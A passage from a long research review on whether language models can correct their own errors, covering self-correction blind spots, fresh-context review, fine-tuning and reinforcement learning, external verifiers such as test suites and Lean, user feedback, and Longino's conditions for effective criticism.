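The ratio also leaves out errors that a model misses in both places. On the harder maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 2.0% of errors in its own turn and 18.1% in the user's message, which gives a blind spot of 89%. If it had corrected errors in its own turn as often as those in the user's message, it would still have missed about 82% of them.

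In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and told the model in every condition to audit the work. In some conditions they also repeated the claim word for word, labelled as a user's message, a calculator's output or a stored memory. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly rejected the claim in none of 30 maths cases when it appeared only in the model's reasoning, but in 26 of 30 when it was also labelled as a memory. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and task, the most effective label raised the rejection rate by between 23 and 93 percentage points. In the other two, the model already rejected at least two thirds of the claims without a label.

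These samples are small, and Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the false claim and rejected it. Models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the claim, so the relabelling made errors more visible without making final answers more accurate. Part of the effect came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags that named no speaker. Relabelling is also limited as a remedy because somebody has to know which claim is false before repeating it.

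### Errors the model made itself

The errors that matter in practice are a model's own, although planted errors are easier to study because the experimenter knows where they are. Tsui also collected wrong answers that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had produced and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

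Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of the errors planted in school maths problems when the errors were in the user's message, but from only 9.9% of its own maths errors. Excluding the two hardest sources of problems raises the second figure only to 12.4%. Planted errors are easier to correct because many of them are in problems that the model can solve.

Missing knowledge looks like the larger problem for these models. They left about nine in ten of their own errors uncorrected even when nothing marked the text as theirs, so the 64.5% is weak evidence of how many real errors attributing the text to another speaker would fix.

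Tsui counted only correct final answers, so a model that noticed an error but could not solve the problem counted as a failure. The models may therefore have noticed some of the errors they didn't correct, and Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the errors they knew enough to catch. Even some of those corrections, though, may have come from a lucky second attempt at the problem. Measuring how well a model can recognise its own bad work requires a test that doesn't also ask for a repair.

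### Rating a patch in a fresh context

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. A model wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from public software projects, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The project's own tests determined whether it was. In one version, the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. In another, it rated the patch in a new conversation, where the researchers presented it in the user's message.

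They scored the ratings by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which Phalod also used for models' confidence. Here it is the chance that a patch that passes the tests has a higher rating than one that fails, with a tie counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

The model's ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when it saw the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 when it had written the patch in an earlier turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it had written it in the same turn. This means it ranked about 1 in 100 pairs of good and bad patches in the wrong order in a fresh context, and 11 in 100 in the same turn. The drop in AUROC came mainly from higher ratings for bad patches.

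This result is good evidence that the model had knowledge it did not use, since it judged the same kind of work much better in a new conversation. However, an AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for a model that ran no tests, and other patches may well be harder to judge. The result is also compatible with Tsui's low figures for real errors, because recognising a bad patch takes less knowledge than writing a good one.

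Testing the critic on another model's patches would not have revealed the problem, because the AUROC on those patches was 0.99 even when the researchers placed them in the critic's own turn. A developer who tests self-review on a fixed set of other models' patches would therefore overestimate how well the system judges its own patches in use.

The remedy is to copy the answer into a new conversation and have the same model review it there. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes this as a general method and suggests it works by removing the blind spot, but does not measure the blind spot directly. The method takes some extra computing time because the model has to read the material again. The reviewer also needs the original question and any files the model used to write the answer.

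### Whether to name the author

When a model reviews an answer in a new conversation, the prompt can either say who wrote the answer or leave that out. Khullar and colleagues found that this made little difference when models rated the security risk of insecure patches, but they did not test it on judgments of correctness. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed a patch to the same model, to another model or to nobody.

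Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, appear to disagree. They had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then had the models score the selections on a seven-point scale. The selections were shown with or without a label naming their source, and the labels were sometimes false. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another language model's. Six of the ten judges both scored "self" selections higher and "other" selections lower than unlabeled ones. The true source made no significant difference to the scores.

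The two results are closer than they sound. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the distance from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of the distance from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "self" label raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered the feasibility score. A shift of this size looks minor in Khullar and colleagues' work because they compared the effect of the wording with the much larger effect of leaving a patch in the model's own turn.

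The tasks also differ. Choosing story elements has no right answer, and Chae and colleagues did not test whether labels have the same effect on tasks that do have one. A label that shifts every score equally would leave AUROC unchanged, because the scores stay in the same order, but it would change how many answers fall below a fixed pass mark. An "other" label could then make a critic reject more bad answers and more good ones. Leaving out the label takes no extra work and avoids any such effect.

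### Adding the word "Wait"

The simplest remedy in Tsui's experiments was to add "Wait" after the wrong answer in the model's turn and let the model continue. This reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. Adding "But" or "However" also helped, though less.

Tsui traces the effect to training data. In common conversation datasets used to train chat models, the typical answer contains no words that signal self-correction. In two large collections of reasoning-model output, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Ordinary chat models have therefore been trained on few answers that stop and correct themselves, but they can continue a correction if someone starts it for them.

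Tsui also examined activations, the long lists of numbers a network computes as it reads text, in two small models. Tsui averaged the difference between the activations for errors in the model's turn and those for errors in the user's message, then subtracted a multiple of that average while the model processed an error in its own turn. On the school maths problems, this raised the share of errors that Llama-3.1-8B corrected from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. So the model's internal record of who is speaking influences correction. However, "Wait" hardly moves the activations in this direction and must work mostly in some other way, possibly by preventing the model from stopping.

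The 89.3% figure has a serious limitation because every planted answer in the experiment was wrong, so there were no right answers to damage. In real use, the word would also follow right answers, and it suggests that something is wrong, much like the prompts in Huang and colleagues' experiments that told a model to find problems. Tsui's results cannot show whether the repairs would outweigh the damage.

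### A mathematical account that does not work

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a formal theory of both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait". They describe how a small disturbance in the activations grows or shrinks as the model writes. The key quantity is the spectral radius, ρ, of the operation that carries the disturbance forward. Broadly, the disturbance dies away if ρ is below 1 and persists or grows if it is not. Their first theorem states that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. Their second states that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction when its effect on the activations, κ, satisfies

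κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is above 1, the right-hand side is negative. One of their models has ρ = 1.31, which gives a threshold of −0.13. Since κ cannot be negative, any word would pass, including one with no effect. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold rules nothing out in this range, but by their first theorem, a blind spot exists only in this range. They fit the "Wait" result by using ρ = 0.95, where the theory predicts no blind spot. The algebra in their proof also yields κ below the threshold, but they then state the opposite.

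Petrova and Vejsiu's explanation does not fit Tsui's experiment either. They treat another person's error as text in the prompt and the model's own error as a disturbance in the activations, but Tsui planted identical text in both cases.

Their measurements raise further doubts. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for four models without any remedy, which is exactly Tsui's average for 14 models, but their own figures for the four are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. The theory gives no good reason to think that the blind spot occurs because errors become harder to undo as later text builds on them, though errors may well become harder to undo in this way.

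### Fine-tuning on examples of correction

If chat models rarely correct themselves because they have seen few corrections, the natural remedy is to train them on more. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (gave it a little extra training) on 5,306 samples of reasoning-model output, and the blind spot fell by 76.0%. Correction improved on maths problems too, although more than 98% of the samples had nothing to do with maths.

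Some of that fall comes from how the blind spot is calculated. On the school maths problems, accuracy with the error in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But accuracy with the error in the user's message dropped from 65.2% to 55.6%, which also makes the blind spot smaller. If that second accuracy had stayed at 65.2%, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, got less from fine-tuning when they measured damage as well as repair. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition maths problems and then revise its answers, and they built several training sets from the results. (They publish changes as shares of all problems; the last two columns convert them to r and s.)

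| Fine-tuning examples | First answer | Second answer | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Wrong answers that the model revised successfully | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| The same, plus right answers that stayed right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

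Training on successful revisions alone made the model more willing to change its answers but no better at choosing which ones to change. Adding right answers that stayed right made it spoil fewer right answers, but also fix fewer wrong ones. In the last row, the model had learned to leave every result as it was, which did no harm but corrected nothing. The best result, a gain of 1.8 points, came almost entirely from spoiling fewer right answers.

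Kumar and colleagues also found that the errors in the training set differed from the errors the model made after training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed collection of old first answers and worse at correcting its new ones.

### Training on invented errors

Generating the errors with a program would be convenient. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this by training three small models on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four invented errors, each followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. They excluded the wrong steps from what the models learned to produce, so that the models would learn to recognise errors without learning to make them.

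The models learned to catch invented errors but missed most natural ones. The natural errors were mistakes made by a copy of each model trained only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of invented errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of invented errors and 20% of natural ones. Final accuracy rose by less than five points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two models and not at all for the third.

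The invented errors might have been unrealistic, so Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 of them at each of 100 places where a model had gone wrong in multiplication. For all three models, the exact natural error turned up at least once in more than 95% of those places. The team did not report the same check for Sudoku, which had the largest drop, so Gemma's multiplication result is the cleaner evidence. It suggests that a model can train on the right kinds of error and still miss them in the places where it tends to make them.

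Flagging an error did not guarantee that the model would correct it. On multiplication, Qwen2.5 flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%. When a model flagged an error but failed to correct it, it almost always repeated the same wrong step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model still assigned that step the highest probability, even after flagging the error.

Using a model's real failures works somewhat better. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, cut failed solutions off halfway, had the model continue each one several times, and kept the continuations that reached the right answer. Fine-tuning on these raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 30.0% to 37.5% on the 2025 AIME, a hard school maths competition. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary correct solutions raised it to 34.7%, so learning from recoveries accounts for at most 2.8 points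 of the gain. On the other six tests, the advantage over ordinary solutions was between 0.6 and 2.4 points. These single-attempt scores don't show whether the model now corrects more errors or makes fewer.

### Rewarding a better second answer

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts during training and receives a reward for good ones. The errors it learns from therefore change as the model does, which avoids the mismatch that Kumar and colleagues found in fine-tuning.

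The training method SCoRe has two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while keeping first answers close to those the model gave before this training. Without that restriction, the model could earn the reward most easily by writing a better first answer and leaving it unchanged. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first. A program checks the answers against an answer key during training, but the model has no key when people use it.

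Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 points on competition maths and 9.1 on short programming tasks. These figures compare the effect of revision before and after training. Gemini 1.5 Flash lost 11.2 points by revising its maths answers before training and gained about 4.4 afterwards. That is still a success, because the model had no outside help and started above 50%. When enough samples were available, using some of them for revisions also worked better than using them all for separate answers. Most prompted methods fail this test or have not been put through it.

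Later reasoning models apply a similar idea within a single long answer, where correcting mistakes along the way can help earn the reward. Tsui found that the blind spot in such models was small and sometimes negative. Across the three sets of planted errors, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% accuracy with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 86.8%, about the same as turning reasoning on.

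### How far training can replace a critic

The best argument for doing without outside critics starts from that result. If a reasoning model treats its own errors just as it treats a user's, being an outsider gives a critic no advantage in itself. The reasoning model can also correct an error as it writes, before later steps depend on it, while a critic usually sees only the finished answer. This skill carries over to new subjects at least to some extent, since the models in *Reflective Recovery* trained only on maths but also improved on programming. Critics also raise false objections, which do the most harm when the author is nearly always right.

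This argument is convincing for errors that the model knows enough to recognise. A second model of similar ability will probably add little in catching arithmetic mistakes, missed cases or contradictions that a well-trained model can find in its own work. If the model still rates its finished answers too highly, having it review them in a fresh context is easier to try than bringing in a different model.

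A model with a blind spot of zero can still miss many of its errors. On the harder maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on a reasoning model's output, recovered from 48.9% of errors in its own turn and 49.1% of errors in the user's message. Its blind spot is almost zero because the two rates are nearly equal.

Most of the remaining errors persist when the model checks its answer again. The model may have learned something false, or the answer may depend on a file it was not given or an event after its training. It may also have misread the question in a way that still seems natural on a second reading. As training removes careless slips, such errors should make up a growing share of those left. That would fit Li's idea of error depth, although the evidence for that idea is thin.

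Training has a further limit. Both SCoRe and *Reflective Recovery* need a program that can check whether an answer is right, so they still rely on external feedback, but at the training stage. Such feedback is plentiful for maths and code, but a legal argument or a plan for a clinic has no answer key. Rewarding only the final answer also gives full reward to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

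A team can adapt Tsui's test of real errors to estimate how many of its model's errors the model would miss even in a fresh context. The team collects wrong answers the model has given, mixes in some right ones, and shows them to the same model in new conversations without saying who wrote them. The model judges whether each answer is right before it tries to fix anything. If it rejects most of the wrong answers and few of the right ones, review in a fresh context may be enough. The team needs a tool, a person or a different model to catch the wrong answers that the model still accepts.

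## Checking answers with tools, tests and people

The first thing to look for is a tool that can check the answer by rule, such as a calculator, a test suite or a proof checker. Such a tool adds information that the author lacked, and it is not affected by the author's false beliefs or misreadings. The strongest kind is a sound verifier, which never accepts an answer that breaks the stated rules. Many simple checkers also never reject an answer that follows them. With a checker that does both, every right answer passes, so the damage rate is zero and any repair raises accuracy, even for an author that is right 99% of the time.

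In an experiment, an answer key has the same effect as a rule checker, but a rule checker also works on new problems that have no answer key. In the Game of 24, few people asked to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 will find 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), but a program can confirm that answer with arithmetic alone.

### The same loop with and without a sound verifier

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 propose an answer, which a checker accepted or rejected. The checker was either GPT-4 itself or a program that never accepts a wrong answer. After a rejection, GPT-4 tried again with its earlier attempts and the feedback in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The tasks were the Game of 24, colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, the block-stacking puzzle Blocksworld, and a version of Blocksworld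 with misleading names for the actions.

| Problems solved by GPT-4, out of 100 | Game of 24 | Colouring | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" as the only feedback | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier, feedback on the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, 15 fresh attempts, no feedback | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
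| Sound verifier, 25 fresh attempts, no feedback | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Most common of 15 answers, no verifier | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered GPT-4's score on three of the four tasks, in two of them mainly because the model rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its verdicts, it rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. Its verdicts on colourings were 72.4% accurate overall, lower than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring. On ordinary Blocksworld, where self-critique helped, it rejected only about 15% of valid plans.

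On three tasks, asking the model again until the verifier accepts does about as well as giving it detailed feedback, and Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first faulty step raised the score from 60 to 87, while 15 fresh attempts reached only 68. With 100 problems, those gaps are too wide to be chance. Feedback seems to help more than another attempt when the model is good enough at the task to use it.

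A verifier can only choose among the answers the author produces. On the disguised puzzle, 25 attempts solved 14 problems, and checking could not have solved the rest.

### Models propose, outside verifiers judge

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) turns this loop into a general design. A language model proposes a plan, and a group of critics examines it. Hard critics check correctness, for example whether the plan meets timing and resource limits or passes unit tests. Soft critics, which can be language models, assess style and preferences. A controller combines their criticisms into the next prompt, and the loop outputs a plan only when every hard critic accepts it. Any plan it outputs therefore satisfies the hard critics' rules, however unreliable the model is, but whether it outputs one at all still depends on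 the model.

Recent results count against a claim on which the design partly rests, that language models cannot plan or check plans by themselves because they retrieve approximate memories of text instead of reasoning. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new tasks modelled on a planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best conventional planning program in the comparison. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) also reports that self-critique improved planning, an effect Stechly and colleagues had found only in ordinary Blocksworld.

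The case for an outside judge does not depend on models being bad at planning, though. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, the same sound plan checker that Stechly and colleagues used, and discarded those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not solve the other 115 tasks, and a person would struggle to tell a valid plan of 200 steps from an invalid one by reading it. (Where a conventional planner can solve the problem, it is also far cheaper. The ones in this comparison typically needed seconds on a single processor core.)

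When a task is impossible, a plan checker correctly rejects every plan, and the loop runs until somebody stops it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) included ten impossible tasks among 50, and the models tested recognised them in under 10% of attempts. Some of those models were small and already old at the time, so newer ones may do better. Other programs can prove that no plan exists, and it makes sense to run one before making many more attempts.

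They also compared writing a whole plan in advance with carrying it out one action at a time, where a single illegal action ended the attempt. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance but only 40% when acting step by step, and adding a critic model did not help. Illegal actions ended most of the failed attempts. A rule check before each action would have blocked them. A check on the finished result comes too late if an action has already deleted a file or sent a payment.

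### Taking the tools away

Most tools are not sound verifiers. A search engine may return a page that is wrong, and the model has to decide what the page implies about its answer. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) had models criticise and revise their own answers using three such tools: Google search for factual questions, a Python interpreter for programs that solve maths problems, and Perspective, a service that scores text for toxicity. They then repeated the procedure without the tools.

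| GPT-3.5 | First answer | Review with the tool | Review without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, average of three sets (word overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 62.1 | 69.8 | 64.4 |
| Maths programs, average of three sets (% correct) | 76.5 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 (lower is better) | 19.2% | 4.0% | 22.3% |

Gou and colleagues describe feedback from tools as crucial, and their results on factual questions support this. Without search, most of the gain disappeared, and an older model, text-davinci-003, gained nothing. The maths results are weaker support. GPT-3.5 kept 5.5 points of its 7-point gain without the interpreter, probably because the interpreter added little. It returned error messages and the final value, but a program can compute the wrong thing without producing an error. On one of the maths sets, text-davinci-003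 fell from 84.0% to 80.7% both with and without the interpreter. So a model with a tool can still change correct answers to wrong ones if it decides which answers to change.

In the toxicity experiment, which has the most impressive-looking result, Perspective both supplied the feedback and graded the final text. The result shows that a model can lower its Perspective score when it can see the score, but not whether readers would find the text less offensive.

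Part of the gain from reviewing answers with search also comes from withholding search when the model writes its first answer, a comparison that Kamoi and colleagues warned is unfair. On HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 scored 42.8 without search and 50.2 when it could search while writing its first answer. Reviewing the answers written with search left the score at 50.0. On the other two datasets, a review with search still added 7 and 12 points to answers written with search. But on the dataset with the 12-point gain, searching during the first answer had lowered the score by more than nine points, so the review mostly recovered that loss.

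### What passing a check certifies

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. If the tests for a sorting function never include an empty list, a function that crashes on an empty list can still pass. The tests give reliable information only about the cases they cover. *AutoPyVerifier* (2026) describes a general trade-off between checks that run as ordinary code, which are dependable but limited, and checks by a language model, which can cover almost anything but make mistakes. Its method has a model write many small checking programs, then searches for a compact set that best predicts whether an answer is good. The selected sets beat the model's first drafts by up to 55 points on a 100-point scale, which suggests that some of the drafts were very poor checks.

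Rules that a model writes need as much scrutiny as its answers. Planners and plan checkers need a formal description of the task, which a language model can translate from the user's request. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on the Planetarium benchmark, models' descriptions mostly had valid syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of them described the task correctly. If the description is wrong, the plan checker VAL would correctly check plans against the wrong task.

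The same limit applies to proof checkers, which are the strictest verifiers in common use. Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because in Lean, 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

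That slip is fairly harmless, since Lean would reject any attempt to prove it. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more worrying, because Lean will accept a proof of it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, around 38 of the 290 theorems with code have files that never state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check does not cover the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who sees a paper with a Lean file could easily assume that the file certifies the paper.

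When Lean rejects a proof, the argument as written has a gap, but the theorem may well be true.

### Machine-checked proof of the enormous theorem

Mathematicians use finite groups to study symmetry, and the classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long, spread across more than 500 articles by roughly 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to rewrite the proof in Lean. The result is 43.1 million lines long, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, has verified every step.

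The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries or a missing condition in a theorem. A human referee can read past a missing condition because the author's meaning is clear, but a proof in Lean fails until someone adds it. Axiom considers 34 departures from the published record noteworthy. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report on the project's site, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, that they proved the theorem by another route.

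This is close to the best result outside checking can give. Generations of experts had relied on these papers, and a checker that shared none of their reading habits found what they had missed. But the agents and the mathematicians directing them still had to find the other route, because the checker did not repair anything.

People still have to read the definitions. According to Xena, the final statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines, including descriptions of all 26 exceptional groups that fit no general family. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those descriptions carefully. The strongest evidence that they are right is the proof. If the file described one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof of it would pass. Reading 5,600 lines is also far less work than reading 43.1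 million.

### What users notice

Most requests to a chatbot come with no formal rules for checking the answer, but the user may object to it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected such objections from real conversations for *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They used a model to remove those that mattered only to one person, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the answers with and without the user's feedback, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision dealt with the objection. The researchers also ran the test with simulated feedback on good answers in which a model had planted an error, such as a reversed condition or a missing step.

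| Issues resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% |

The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look. The judge assessed whether the revision addressed the objection, which favours a model that has read the objection. A model that obeyed a mistaken user would also count as a success. A person who repeated some of the judgements on real conversations agreed only weakly with the judge (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For planted errors the kappa was 0.81, so those rows are better evidence that feedback helps. Neither test included answers with nothing wrong, so the damage rate is unknown.

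The amount of detail in the feedback mattered more here than it did for GPT-4 in most of the planning and reasoning tests. Feedback that gave the correction raised Qwen3-8B's score on planted errors by 31.6 points, compared with 16.7 for feedback that only described the problem and 10.3 for a bare "wrong". Nearly half of the largest gain therefore came from giving the model the correction. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this sort of help to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions. A person who keeps prompting until the answer looks right is doing the checking, and often some of the solving. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that experts help write the rules once for each kind of task, users clarify each request once, and programs do the repeated checking.

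Still, users notice problems that model reviewers miss. Don-Yehiya and colleagues identified the 215 real cases in which Gemini 3 Flash resolved the issue only when it had user feedback. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the revisions made with and without feedback, but not the feedback itself, and asked which was better. It chose the revision that fixed the problem only 34% of the time and the other one 63% of the time. In 205 such cases with planted errors, it chose correctly 54.6% of the time. Revisions made with feedback more often changed facts or logic or added missing content. A larger share of the changes made without feedback were to tone and layout, and the judge seems to have favored such changes.

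Errors that a model cannot fix unaided are also harder for it to judge. As a judge of Qwen3-8B's revisions, Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, but 72.2% when it would have needed feedback. The study does not establish what the users knew that the models did not. The likely explanation is that users know what they meant to ask and can see what happened when they ran the command or followed the recipe. A user's report is therefore worth collecting even when a strong model has approved the answer, although a model may resist correct feedback.

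### Dividing the task

Most tasks have some requirements that a program can check and others that need judgement. In a travel plan, a program can add up the costs and check that each train leaves after the previous one arrives, but it cannot determine whether the third day would exhaust an elderly parent. Some requirements can be only partly checked. Kambhampati and colleagues turned "suggest a variety of attractions" into an automatic check for one travel benchmark. This is reasonable, but a plan could pass any such check and still bore the traveller.

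The person setting up the review should consider whether a program could check each requirement. If it could, someone should read the rule the program applies before anyone relies on it, especially if a model wrote the rule. It also helps to try the checker on a few answers already known to be good or bad. If it rejects a good answer, one of its rules is wrong or stricter than the task requires.

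The hard checks should run first, since they usually take little time or compute, and there is little point in debating the style of a travel plan that would make someone miss a train. They should run again after every revision, because a change that a critic asked for can easily break something that worked before. If the new version fails, the last version that passed is still available.

Programs can't settle questions such as whether the evidence supports a conclusion, whether something important is missing, or whether the rules capture what the user wanted. Just calling an answer "wrong" doesn't help much here, because nobody can confirm it by running a check. The critic has to give reasons, and someone has to be able to tell good reasons from bad ones.

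## Longino's four conditions for effective criticism

Scientists often have to judge reasons that no program can check, such as whether a set of results supports a theory. Helen Longino's account of science explains how a community can do this well even though every member overlooks something. She developed it in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), and several essays.

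### How assumptions connect evidence to a hypothesis

A doctor who knows what measles looks like will take red bumps on a person's skin as evidence of measles. To someone without that background knowledge, the bumps are just as consistent with the person being healthy. *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* (Sample, 2023) attributes this example to Longino's 1990 book.

Researchers face the same gap. In *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), Longino points out that data can consist of correlations while the hypotheses they support are about causes. Logic alone does not lead from one to the other, so a background assumption has to connect them. Two scientists with different assumptions can therefore take the same data as evidence for different hypotheses. In *How Values Can Be Good for Science* (2004), Longino gives the example of a hormone whose level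 is correlated with some behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes. The hormone could also be a by-product or an effect.

The doctor relies on beliefs about measles in general but does not have to assume that this patient has it, so the reasoning is not circular. Wray (1999), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, places the view between two older ones. Positivists thought that evidence supports a hypothesis through formal rules, much as premises support a conclusion in logic, which makes it hard to explain why supporters of competing theories sometimes appeal to the same data. Holists such as Thomas Kuhn thought that a theory shapes what its supporters observe, so data cannot decide between rival theories. On that view, it is hard to explain how supporters of rival theories can argue productively.

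Scientists seldom state their background assumptions, because they take them for granted. Someone who does not share an assumption is more likely to notice that the argument depends on it. Criticism cannot remove every assumption, since nobody can reason from evidence without any, but once someone states one, the community can defend it, change it or give it up. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of communities, which depends on how well their members criticise one another's work and comes in degrees, so a careful scientist working alone cannot make up for the lack of critics.

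A language model that misreads a question the same way every time is in a similar position.

### The four conditions

Wray reports the philosopher Louise Antony's objection that social interaction can strengthen biases or even create them. Longino also thinks that "not just any form of interaction will do", and her four conditions describe the kind that will.

**Recognised venues.** The community must have publicly recognised places for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity* (Lee and Schunn, 2011) gives journals and conferences as examples. A community fails this condition if people voice doubts only in private, or if they are allowed to question a result but not the method behind it.

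**Uptake.** The community "must not merely tolerate dissent". Its beliefs and theories have to change over time in response to criticism, so publishing objections and then carrying on as before is not enough. Members do not have to give in to every critic, since they can also respond with new data or better arguments. In the 2004 essay, Longino adds that a community may keep an assumption that lacks firm support, as long as it does not conflict with accepted data or with the community's goals, values and other assumptions. Members then only have to admit that the assumption is open to doubt and become less confident in it.

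**Shared standards.** Critics must be able to appeal to publicly recognised standards that make their criticism relevant to the community's goals. These standards oblige members to consider relevant criticism, so nobody can dismiss an objection on private grounds, but they also limit how much criticism members have to consider. They can include research goals, methods, background assumptions and ethical guidelines. Critics can challenge a standard too, but they have to hold others fixed while they do. Outsiders who share only some of the standards may also use those to evaluate the community's work.

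**Equality of intellectual authority** requires agreement to come from critical discussion that includes all relevant perspectives. Agreement reached through political or economic power, or by keeping dissenters out, does not count.

Longino wrote in 2004 that the conditions she proposes may not be the ones people finally settle on, but that scientific method needs something like them in addition to its rules for observation and reasoning.

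### From equality to tempered equality

The 1990 version of the last condition, which Sample quotes, is that "intellectual authority must be shared equally among qualified practitioners". The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected in 1995 that equality was a mistake, and that Longino had tacitly admitted this by adding "qualified". Wray thinks Goldman misunderstood the condition, because it is meant to prevent agreement produced by power or exclusion.

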